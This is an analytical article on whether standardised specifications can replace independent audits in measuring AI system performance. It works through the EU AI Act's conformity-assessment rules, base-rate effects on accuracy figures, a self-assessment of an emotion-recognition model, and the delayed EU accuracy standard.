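# Third-party auditing and standardised specifications in the evaluation of AI system performance

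## Who sets the test and who runs it

People measure an AI system's performance with figures such as the share of tumours that a scan-reading program finds or the share of exam questions that a chatbot answers correctly. Producing these figures takes data, expertise and access to the system, so buyers, regulators and the public usually rely on somebody else to do it. Often they rely on the supplier, the company that makes or sells the system (the EU's AI Act uses the word "provider"), which gains from a good result. The two most discussed remedies are third-party auditing, in which a body independent of the supplier checks the figure, and standardised specifications, which set out in advance what to measure and how. Some people hope that detailed specifications will make auditors largely unnecessary. They argue that if a specification leaves the supplier nothing to choose, the supplier can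 test its own system and everyone saves the cost of an independent test.

That argument combines two separate questions: who chooses the test, and who runs it or checks the run. Choosing the test means choosing a metric and test conditions. The metric is the quantity reported as performance, such as the share of true cases a system detects. The test conditions are everything that stays fixed during the test: the data, the population they come from, the thresholds, the software set-up and the number of attempts. A specification can fix any of these, as well as a pass mark. A standard is a specification adopted by a recognised standards body.

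| | The supplier runs the test | An outsider runs or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The supplier chooses metric and conditions** | A developer picks the benchmarks for its own launch announcement and scores itself | An auditor checks the accuracy figure in a supplier's brochure |
| **A standard, law or public body fixes them** | A maker of radio equipment tests to a European standard and signs its own declaration | An independent laboratory tests children's products against US safety rules |

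The lower row shows that a detailed specification can be combined with either self-testing or outside testing. European radio law comes close to the hoped-for replacement of auditors with documents. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report by two European standards bodies, a manufacturer that uses harmonised standards may assess its own equipment, while one that does not must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU state. (Harmonised standards are written at the European Commission's request; once the EU's Official Journal cites one, following it creates a presumption of compliance with the law.) The EU AI Act has a similar rule for some systems. American rules for children's products set written requirements, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission still requires independent tests, according to Carnahan and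 Phelps's *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST. New York City's audits of hiring software and the US government's tests of face recognition also combine a test set by others with an outside tester.

### The vocabulary of checking

Engineers and lawyers had terms for most of these roles long before AI. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements set for it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, classifies it by who carries it out. In first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own product. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer does. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. A consultant who acts for the supplier and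 under its control still counts as first party. AI researchers often use the terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses "second-party" for evaluators whom the developer contracts. Readers therefore have to check who controlled the evaluator when an evaluation is called "external".

After a test, somebody must state that the result meets the requirements. This statement is called a declaration if the supplier makes it and certification if a third party does. In accreditation, an independent body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its job. The party that runs the test need not be the one that makes the statement. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, notes that US regulations sometimes require a third-party test to support a supplier's own declaration. Market surveillance comes later, when public authorities check products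 already on sale.

"Audit" is the most loosely used of these terms, so the word alone doesn't establish that an independent party did the assessment. In the strict sense, an audit is a third-party assessment of a supplier's claims or practices against stated criteria, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary adds that the criteria must exist before the audit starts. Everyday use is broader, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" would be a more apt term when a product team examines its own system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a 2026 review of published audits of how AI components work together, found that most had no external, independent auditor and over half did not specify an auditor's role. About two-thirds of the audits reviewed were concepts or proposals, so the finding describes a young research literature better than commercial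 practice.

### Standards for products, for tests and for companies

The claim that a system "meets the standard" can have quite different meanings, because standards cover different things. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material. A test method describes how to apply the pressure to a sample, and may be in the same document or a separate one. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives an AI example of a test-method document, ISO/IEC TS 4213, which describes how to assess the performance of machine-learning classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories).

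Only performance standards and test methods bear directly on a measured figure. ISO/IEC 42001, probably the best-known AI standard, is instead a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation sets up, runs and keeps improving its internal processes for AI. Certification involves an outside audit, but the auditor examines the company's procedures. Two companies could both hold the certificate while one sells a classifier that finds 95% of cases and the other sells one that finds 60%. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for those who audit such management systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that it governs the auditors' impartiality but does not address the grade of evidence behind their findings.

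There is still a serious argument for management standards, because nobody can test software exhaustively. According to CEN and CENELEC, this is why European assessors of medical software under the older device directives expected to inspect the developer's full quality system and did not consider product checks sufficient. Good process may well make good performance more likely, but a buyer cannot learn from it how well the system performs.

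### One classifier, several true figures

The table shows how much a supplier can change a system's reported performance by choosing the metric and the test population. The example is a classifier that screens people for a disease. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people for whom it raises an alarm, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is 95%. The table gives results for 10,000 people in a test population where half are ill and in one where 1% are, and adds a dummy program that never raises an alarm.

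| Per 10,000 people | Classifier, 50% ill | Classifier, 1% ill | Dummy, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 4,500 | 90 | 0 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 | 0 |
| Correctly cleared | 4,750 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 92.5% | 94.95% | 99% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 94.7% | 15.4% | no alarms |

The classifier is the same in both populations, but an alarm means something different because the mix of people has changed. If *p* is the share of people who are ill, the share of alarms that are true is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). This is below one half when *p* is under about 5.3%, so in any ordinary screening programme for a rare disease, most of this classifier's alarms would be false. Yet its accuracy rises slightly as the disease gets rarer, because more of the people tested are healthy. The dummy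 is more accurate still, even though it finds no one who is ill.

A supplier selling to a clinic where 1% of patients are ill could truthfully write "94.7% of alarms are correct" after testing on a sample in which half the patients are ill, or "95% accurate" after testing on the clinic's own mix of patients. The clinic could not tell from either figure that about 85 in 100 of its alarms will be false.

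Requiring suppliers to report sensitivity and specificity side by side would close this particular gap, since neither depends on the mix in the calculation above. Suppliers could still influence the results in other ways. A test set full of advanced, obvious cases raises sensitivity. Moving the alarm threshold can raise sensitivity while lowering specificity, and a supplier can then advertise whichever figure looks better. The number of attempts also affects the result, since a system that solves a problem 60% of the time has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries. A specification has to fix the test cases, the threshold and the number of attempts before readers can tell what a reported figure means from the supplier's compliance alone.

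A supplier can miss problems in its own system without intending to hide them. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a complete self-assessment of a program that reads emotions from faces, based on a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The starting model sorted faces into four emotions with about 54% accuracy, but its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% expected if it rated all four emotions equally likely. Neither the accuracy figure nor an earlier assessment that relied on documents had revealed this problem. The researchers found it only when they tested the model itself.

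The researchers then rebuilt the model, reached 68.19% accuracy against a minimum of 60%, and concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy for people over 70 was 45.61%. They disclosed this figure but accepted it because they could find no more training data for that age group and because older people were not the main audience of the art installation that used the program. They added that other uses would require a fix before certification. Their decision may have been reasonable, but they were judging a system they had built, and a different assessor might have decided otherwise.

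### Four premises

The case for letting standards replace outside tests needs four things to be true at once.

1. Experts can fix the right metrics and test conditions in advance.
2. Results under those conditions predict results in use.
3. Suppliers run the test correctly and report it honestly.
4. Authorities catch and punish false declarations after sale.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the methods for evaluating AI as still maturing. Standards also take time to produce. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a review of AI accountability by a US Commerce Department agency, puts the usual time from first proposal to published ISO/IEC standard at about three years, long enough for a supplier to replace its product several times. The same review found that many standards offer ways to measure a risk without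 setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable, partly because technical committees hesitate to settle questions of value, such as how far error rates may differ between ethnic groups. Even a standard about testing may not prescribe specific tests. Under the risk-based approach in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), the tester identifies the system's risks and then selects suitable tests. That may be sensible for such varied products, but it leaves much of the choice to whoever applies the standard.

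The second premise can fail even when the test is a good one. The simplest case is the clinic that buys a system because of its results on a half-and-half sample. Another is concept drift, in which the incoming data change over time and the system's performance declines. The labels in the test data can also be wrong, so a system can agree with them and still be wrong about the patients. In the ISO/IEC testing document, "ground truth" means the label attached to a test item, which, according to a note, does not always match the real-world value.

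The most extensive numbers on the third premise come from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that a second tester would need to repeat the run, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published scores. The outsiders' reports gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' gave none. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

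Missing settings do not prove dishonesty, and the 5% threshold does not allow for chance variation. By these figures, developers document less than outsiders do, but outsiders also document very little, and a binding specification could correct both problems. Selective omission is harder to excuse, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found developers' reporting weak in precisely the areas where bad findings could harm their reputation or attract regulators. However, some developers told the researchers that meaningful tests for many social impacts do not exist.

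The fourth premise is about deterrence. Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's own declaration is the usual choice when the consequences of a faulty product are low, when suitable penalties exist, or when someone can remove bad products from the market. If a supplier stands to gain $1 million from an inflated figure and has a 2% risk of discovery, the fine must exceed $50 million for the supplier to lose money on average. Detection also requires an authority that can repeat the test on the product as sold, but when software changes every few weeks, the version the supplier tested may no longer be on the market.

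### What a standard saves

Cost gives the argument much of its appeal. An industry shares the one-time cost of a standard, whereas suppliers pay for an audit of each product and again for each major update. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records an estimate from the US Chamber of Commerce that an AI audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars", a sum that is hardest for small firms to afford. Another respondent, the Certification Working Group, replied that audits cost little compared with developing the system, and both claims can be true for different suppliers.

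To illustrate the saving with invented figures, suppose that fifty products each need testing at first release and after four major updates, for a total of 250 tests. Bespoke audits at $300,000 each would cost $75 million. Writing a standard for $5 million and running each test in-house for $50,000 would cost $17.5 million. The standard would recover its cost after 20 tests, so a bespoke audit is cheaper for a one-off system.

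But suppose an outside laboratory, following the same standard, charges $100,000 per test. The total is then $30 million. On these figures, most of the saving comes from sharing a test, and rather little from not using an outside laboratory. Some respondents to NTIA reasoned similarly and proposed a common standards board so that auditors would not each have to pay to develop their own criteria. Standards also have running costs. NTIA priced the set of documents its respondents had cited at over $1,700, and users must buy them again whenever they are revised.

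### The case for keeping the outsider

Advocates of independent evaluation argue from incentives. Even under a strict standard, a supplier that tests its own system decides which borderline results to rerun and which odd readings to treat as equipment faults. An independent tester has less reason to resolve such doubts in the product's favour. It can also use test data that the supplier has never seen and so cannot tune the system to, which is nearly impossible when the supplier runs the test. NTIA partly accepted this reasoning, concluding that required independent evaluations, where the risk warrants them, provide a check on false claims and an incentive to build better methods. Under ANSI's guidance, third-party testing likewise suits cases where the risks of non-compliance are high.

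The case for third-party auditing also has weak premises. One respondent told NTIA that market incentives may favour lax auditors, and another counted only a few people and organisations able to audit the most advanced models. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* reports fears of rote checklists and "audit-washing", in which a favourable report makes a poor system look respectable. Diakopoulos notes that an audit only produces information. Its value depends on the auditor's independence, methods and access to the system, and on whether anyone acts on the findings.

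The shortage of standards also hinders third-party auditing. Some business groups opposed compulsory audits because there were no mature criteria to audit against. The accounting firm PwC, which sells audits, told NTIA that the word "audit" means little without an accepted body of standards. Auditors are among those asking for standards, which counts against the view that standards would make auditors unnecessary.

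If suppliers misreport the results of a sound test, an outside laboratory will expose them by repeating the prescribed procedure. But repeating a procedure that measures the wrong thing will only reproduce the supplier's misleading figure, so in that case an outsider can help only if free to choose other data or another metric. That freedom is hard to reconcile with the strict meaning of an audit, whose criteria must be settled before the auditor arrives.

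## The EU AI Act: when following a standard removes the outside assessor

Under the EU's AI Act, some suppliers who follow a standard may do without an outside assessor, which is the exchange that advocates of standards hope for. The rule is in Article 43, which sets the procedure for conformity assessment, the check that a "high-risk" AI system meets the Act's requirements, and determines who carries it out. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration control. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party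 conformity assessment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the paragraph of Article 43 on regulated products and postponed the dates from which suppliers must comply. Many online copies of the Act are out of date as a result. The European Commission's *Article 43*, on its help site for the Act, shows the old paragraph under a notice about the change, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* runs the deleted sentences together with the new ones.

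### Who needs an outside assessor

The article first covers biometric systems, including those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by bodily traits or infer their emotions. A supplier that has applied harmonised standards to meet the requirements may choose either internal control under Annex VI or assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. Under internal control, the supplier checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process. Suppliers have the same choice if they apply common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where suitable standards are missing.

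The supplier must use a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if it has applied a standard only in part or not at all, or if common specifications exist but it has not applied them. If a standard is published in the Official Journal with a restriction, the supplier must also use a notified body for the restricted part.

When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. But this rule only applies to the Annex VII procedure. As far as Article 43 goes, a supplier that has fully applied the standards could check its own face recognition system and sell it to the police without any outside assessment.

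For the other seven areas in Annex III, suppliers assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control. The supplier of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, does this whether it applies every relevant standard or none. Applying a standard still makes compliance easier to show, but no outside assessor is required in either case. Before this assessment, a supplier may also, under certain conditions, treat a system in a listed area as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation.

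AI in regulated products is assessed through the procedure in the relevant product law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws require a notified body to assess risky products, whatever standards the manufacturer follows. Others allow a manufacturer to assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

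A manufacturer may have assessed its own products for years under such a law. If it now adds an AI safety component, it has to bring in a notified body until AI standards cover every requirement.

The old text made this option uncertain, because AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires third-party assessment. The European Union has now clarified that the high-risk label does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to choose a procedure involving a third party. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies. The Omnibus also removed machinery from this part of the Act. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

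| System | Supplier fully applies the standards | Standards missing or only partly applied |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Supplier chooses internal control or a notified body | Notified body |
| The other seven listed areas | Internal control | Internal control |
| Product whose law allows self-assessment to standards | Self-assessment, if AI standards also cover every requirement | Notified body |
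| Product whose law always requires a notified body | Notified body | Notified body |

Standards make a difference to the assessor's role in the top row and the third. In most of the listed areas, someone who promotes AI standards as a way to spare suppliers a compulsory audit is promising to remove something that the Act does not require. (This is a count of legal categories. There may be many more biometric products on the market than, say, systems that assist judges.)

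Article 43 empowers the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the other seven areas, without new legislation by Parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### What the notified body does

The notified body, the outside assessor that following a standard can remove, mainly reads documents. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the technical documentation of the particular system and the supplier's quality management system, meaning the procedures the company uses to design, develop and test its AI.

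The notified body can examine a system more closely if it still has doubts about it. It starts with the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the data the supplier used to train and test the system. If it needs more evidence, it can require the supplier to provide it or to run further tests. If it is still not satisfied with the supplier's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and found them insufficient.

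Ordinarily, the supplier runs the tests and the notified body reviews the results. Annex VII does not require test data that the supplier has never seen. A notified body could use data new to the supplier in its own tests, but it runs those only after finding fault with the supplier's work.

After certification, the notified body periodically audits the supplier to check that it keeps to the approved quality system. It may also visit the premises where the supplier develops and tests its AI, and run additional tests on certified systems. The Omnibus extended this surveillance to high-risk AI in regulated products.

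Suppliers normally choose and pay their notified body, which raises the worry that it may be lenient with a customer. Annex VII offers some protection by requiring the supplier to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The Omnibus goes further where a company builds a system on its own general-purpose AI model, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. In these cases, the Commission takes responsibility for any compulsory third-party assessment. The supplier still pays, but the Commission delegates the work to a notified body acting on its behalf and can withdraw the job if the body performs badly.

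### One face recognition supplier, two procedures

If the rules already applied and harmonised standards covered every requirement, a company could sell a system that uses a venue's cameras to spot people on a watch list without having to show it to an outsider first. The company would need to follow the standards in full and choose internal control. Its engineers would run the accuracy tests, using whatever biometric test method the standards prescribed. Its compliance staff would check the quality system and the documentation, and a manager would sign the declaration of conformity.

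Now suppose the company departs from the standards on one point, because it prefers its own way of measuring errors in poor light. It must then apply to a notified body and hand over its documentation. The assessor notices that the test data contain few night-time images and orders further tests. If the new results are convincing, the company gets its certificate even though the assessor has never run the system. If they are unconvincing, the assessor tests the system directly. If the fault lies in the training data, the company has to retrain the system before it can apply again.

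The two procedures also differ after the system is sold. Both require a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, changes that the supplier planned and documented from the start do not count as substantial. Under internal control, the company itself judges whether an update is substantial. Under Annex VII, the company must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides what the change requires. For software with frequent updates, losing the outside review of changes may matter more than losing the original review.

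### The assessor's fee and the cost of compliance

Whichever procedure it uses, the company pays for a quality management system, risk management, suitable data, testing, documentation and monitoring after sale. Using a notified body adds its fee, staff time spent answering questions, any extra tests, later audits and the wait for a certificate. Following the standards in full removes only these additional burdens.

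Self-assessment saves a larger share of compliance costs for suppliers that already have most of the required procedures. To use invented figures, suppose a notified body charges €20,000. Self-assessment would cut the total bill by about 9% for a start-up that must also spend €200,000 on a quality system and other compliance work. It would cut the bill by 40% for an established company that needs only €30,000 of further work.

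In the seven areas where internal control is the rule, a standard can save money only by making compliance itself cheaper, which it may well do. The European Union cited the late arrival of standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons why compliance had been more burdensome than expected. It also wants new standards that cover the AI Act and product law together, so that manufacturers do not have to test and document the same thing twice. Smaller companies get a simplified documentation form that notified bodies must accept. These savings come from clearer and lighter duties, so a supplier would benefit with or without an outside assessor.

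### Dates, standards and the supply of assessors

Suppliers do not yet have to follow any of these procedures. The rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026), and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027). Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If one unit is sold before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same.

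The delay in producing standards directly affects who checks biometric systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the necessary standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others, including the one on accuracy, were still in development.

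A biometric supplier's choice of internal control depends on standards for the requirements that the system itself must meet. The published standard covers the supplier's quality management, which the Act deals with separately, so it is not enough by itself to allow that choice. If the rules applied today and the Commission had adopted no common specifications, every supplier of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body.

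There may be few outside assessors to choose from. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported in March 2026 that the testing company DEKRA said it was the first to gain accreditation for assessing biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, but a national authority must still designate an accredited body before it can act as a notified body under the Act.

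Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that legislators had left almost two years largely unused. It expected that designation might not begin until early 2027, once the EU and national governments had adopted the necessary rules. Its members would then have less than two years to get designated and assess all the medical AI that needs a certificate by August 2028. Team-NB's members sell these assessments, so it has an interest in faster designation, but the arithmetic is sound. If the same timetable held for biometrics, where the rules apply eight months earlier, assessors would have less than a year.

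The Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies that already work under the product laws assess high-risk AI covered by those laws, if their existing notification shows that they meet certain of the Act's conditions. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. Biometric systems outside product law have no such pool of existing assessors. Without complete standards to follow or an available notified body, a supplier could not lawfully put a new biometric system on the market. Late standards therefore increase demand for outside assessors while they are scarce, which gives suppliers a strong reason to want the standards soon, in addition to avoiding the assessor's fee.

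### What one team could check for itself

The emotion recognition program that Autischer and colleagues assessed belongs to the one listed area in which standards can remove the outsider. It drives an interactive film that changes its story according to the viewer's expression. (The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.)

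The original program was no longer in active development, so the researchers rebuilt it to match its documented behaviour as closely as they could, and started from that version. The Fraunhofer catalogue covers six dimensions of trustworthiness, but they assessed only reliability and fairness. They didn't have time to assess others with the same medium level of risk.

Full access to the model let the researchers calculate its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its confidence over the possible answers. With four emotions, the maximum is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. The starting model scored 1.38 and the improved model 0.53, while average confidence rose to 78.7%. They also darkened, blurred and partly covered the test faces. Accuracy stayed above 66% with simulated headscarves, caps and hair but fell to 54.89% on blurred images. A notified body could order such measurements,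 but under Annex VII it would not normally take them itself.

Deciding whether the results were good enough was harder. Accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between women and men and by 7.85 points between the racial groups with the best and worst results. The researchers judged both gaps acceptable, but no harmonised standard existed to set a limit. Their labels for race, gender and age relied on another automatic classifier, whose mistakes would carry over into the fairness figures.

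The improvement in accuracy is also less clear than it looks, because the researchers evaluated the improved model on a new collection of images. They had added another dataset and halved the number of "calm" faces, which may account for some of the gain. Nothing suggests that they meant to flatter their system, and they published these details. A commercial supplier under internal control would not have to show them to an outsider before sale.

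The exercise also fell well short of legal conformity. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the researchers noted that a real supplier would need a quality management system, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment. Because the supplier would have no standards to follow, that assessment would have to involve a notified body.

The notified body might not have done better. An earlier assessment based on documents had missed the low confidence, and the Annex VII procedure also begins with documents. An assessor would have found the problem quickly by asking for confidence scores, but would have missed it by accepting the accuracy figure. The value of an outside assessor in this case depends almost entirely on whether they are willing and able to ask for tests that the supplier has not thought of.

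### The dispute over self-assessment

*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) argues that letting suppliers certify their own systems conflicts with basic principles of independent oversight, especially in areas such as education, employment and migration. The policy paper, written for the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, calls on the Commission to use its power under Article 43 to require third-party audits in the seven areas that now have internal control. It also calls for repeated audits over a system's life and a central register of the results. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business if third-party audits were required.

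The paper's evidence is two cases in which outsiders exposed problems that internal checks had not detected or disclosed. The first is a system in Rotterdam for finding welfare fraud, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. The second is hiring software from the company Workday. A US court granted "conditional certification" in that case, a procedural step that allowed an age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of a group. The court did not find that the claim was true, so the paper overstates its case when it treats the decision as certifying that the software had a discriminatory effect.

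Even the Rotterdam case only partly supports compulsory assessment by notified bodies. Journalists and other outsiders with no contract with the supplier uncovered such problems, often by examining how a system affected people. This differs from reviewing the supplier's documentation before sale. Berendt and colleagues seem aware of the difference, since they count academics, journalists and affected communities as third parties and accept that external audits cannot guarantee a safe system. Their argument supports giving more outsiders access better than it supports extending Annex VII as it stands.

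They also argue that committees dominated by large companies write most of the standards, while civil society groups often have only observer status. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. If they are right, a biometric supplier that follows the standards and chooses internal control may be testing its system against criteria that its own industry largely wrote. The criteria may still be good, since engineers from industry know things about these systems that few others do. But skipping the notified body removes an independent assessor who might notice that a system meets the standard and still works poorly.

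Defenders of self-assessment reply that suppliers still face serious consequences after the sale. Market surveillance authorities can investigate, order corrections and impose fines, and people harmed by a faulty system can sue. On paper, the Commission's AI Office has considerable powers over the systems it supervises. It may enter business premises, copy data, order a company to give access to its AI, appoint independent auditors, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate. An inspector with these powers can investigate more deeply than a notified body usually does.

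Surveillance is also cheaper for the industry as a whole, because authorities can concentrate on suspicious cases and leave careful suppliers alone. But authorities see only the systems they have the staff and a reason to inspect, whereas a notified body sees every system that needs its certificate, and does so before anyone has been harmed. It is too early to know how often authorities will inspect systems, because the duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and many existing products will remain exempt for longer.

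Liability has a related limit, because a person can sue only after noticing the harm and tracing it to the system. Someone injured by a faulty product usually knows about the injury, but a job applicant whom a program wrongly ranks near the bottom may never learn of the error, or even that the employer used a program. This makes the Act's assignment of assessors awkward, because suppliers generally assess themselves in employment and education, where victims are least likely to notice errors and bring them to court. Outside assessors are more likely to check regulated products, whose failures are easier to see.

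That arrangement has a practical defence. Product assessors have decades of experience and established tests, while an assessor examining hiring software next year would have no finished standard and few qualified colleagues. The Commission may reconsider once there is a standard and enough qualified assessors. To judge whether internal control has worked by then, it will need to know how many declarations were wrong. In the seven areas without notified bodies, that information can come only from authorities that inspect systems already in use, or from outsiders who manage to test them without the supplier's help.

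## The EU's accuracy standard: fixed metrics or a method for choosing them

A biometric supplier that wants to avoid using a notified body will have to follow certain standards, including one on accuracy that is not yet finished. The supplier will run either a test that experts chose or one that it chose itself, depending on how much the accuracy standard specifies.

The standard is based on Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The supplier must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities, which oversee weights and measures.

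Article 15 contains no metric or pass mark. Under the Act's annex on technical documentation, a supplier must keep signed and dated test reports, justify its metrics, and state the accuracy it expects overall and for the particular groups of people the system is meant to be used on. The supplier still chooses the metrics, though these duties could embarrass one that picked a flattering metric.

The Act's preamble mentions EU laws on weighing and measuring instruments as a model for honest measurement. The comparison is a little optimistic, because an inspector can check a shop scale against a reference weight, but there is no known correct ranking of job applicants against which to check an AI system that ranks them. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found it uncertain whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15 mentions.

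Vague wording is normal in EU product law, where legislators state the result they want and leave the technical detail to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think this works less well for accuracy than for lifts or machinery. To decide whether a system is accurate enough, someone has to select metrics, balance them against each other, choose test data and set a threshold. Each choice requires judging which errors matter. The researchers expect the European standard to prescribe a procedure and leave the judgements to suppliers and, in the end, to enforcement authorities.

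### What the Commission asked for

The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC (M/593) defined accuracy as "the capability of the AI system to perform the task" it was built for, with statistical accuracy as only one possible metric. This definition addressed an earlier objection from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that the draft Act relied on accuracy metrics, which can be misleading. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, called the new definition a step in the right direction.

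In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request because the Act had changed before adoption and the standards were late. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) keeps the definition. Its wording lets suppliers choose the metric, since it requires standards that make them "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate the effectiveness of accuracy metrics" and levels, considering the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

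But in the same section, the Commission also asked for metrics and tools "specific to certain AI systems", to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels". That sounds much more like a fixed test, perhaps with a pass mark. The standards bodies need to provide these metrics and tools only "where justified", and the Commission did not explain what would justify them.

The general part of the request is similarly qualified. "Where applicable", standards must include "methods for verification, validation and testing procedures, objectively verifiable criteria" and practical ways to assess compliance. They may cover particular sectors and may address biometric systems specifically. The Commission therefore allows a fixed biometric test but does not require one.

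The checklist for reviewing finished standards is stricter. The European Commission described it in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product and its properties rather than the company's competence or resources. A standard that told suppliers to pick a sensible metric and write down their reasons would satisfy much of the request but fit this checklist poorly. When about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, they found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

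### Quality management first, accuracy later

The standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, has got furthest. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it. The Commission had considered using the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, instead, but decided against it because the two standards define "risk" differently and have different aims.

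The accuracy standard has run into more difficulty. The replacement request left barely two months until the August 2025 deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) moved the target to the fourth quarter of 2026. They also asked their joint AI committee, JTC 21, to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key participants opposed this departure from the usual consensus process.

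At that time a single draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, was to cover both accuracy and robustness. Spain's AI supervisory agency still expected this in December 2025, when it revised its guide for suppliers (AESIA, 2025). The plan appears to have changed since. DIN, the German standards institute, lists part 2 on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the summary there describes a document about transparency. DIN also lists a new part 4, "Accuracy", which began on 4 August 2026 and has no draft yet.

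The committee has probably split up and renumbered the series and left the old title of part 2 in place by oversight. If so, the January draft does not contain an accuracy test. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the standards-tracking site StandICT.eu, says part 4 will provide requirements and guidance on accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector", which suggests a general standard.

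Part 4 will almost certainly miss the target of late 2026. A European standard has to go through a public enquiry and a formal vote by the national members, and the Commission then reviews it before citing it in the Official Journal. The committee can presumably save time by reusing the accuracy half of the joint draft, but even December 2027, when the rules for the listed areas start to apply, looks tight. The request expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it.

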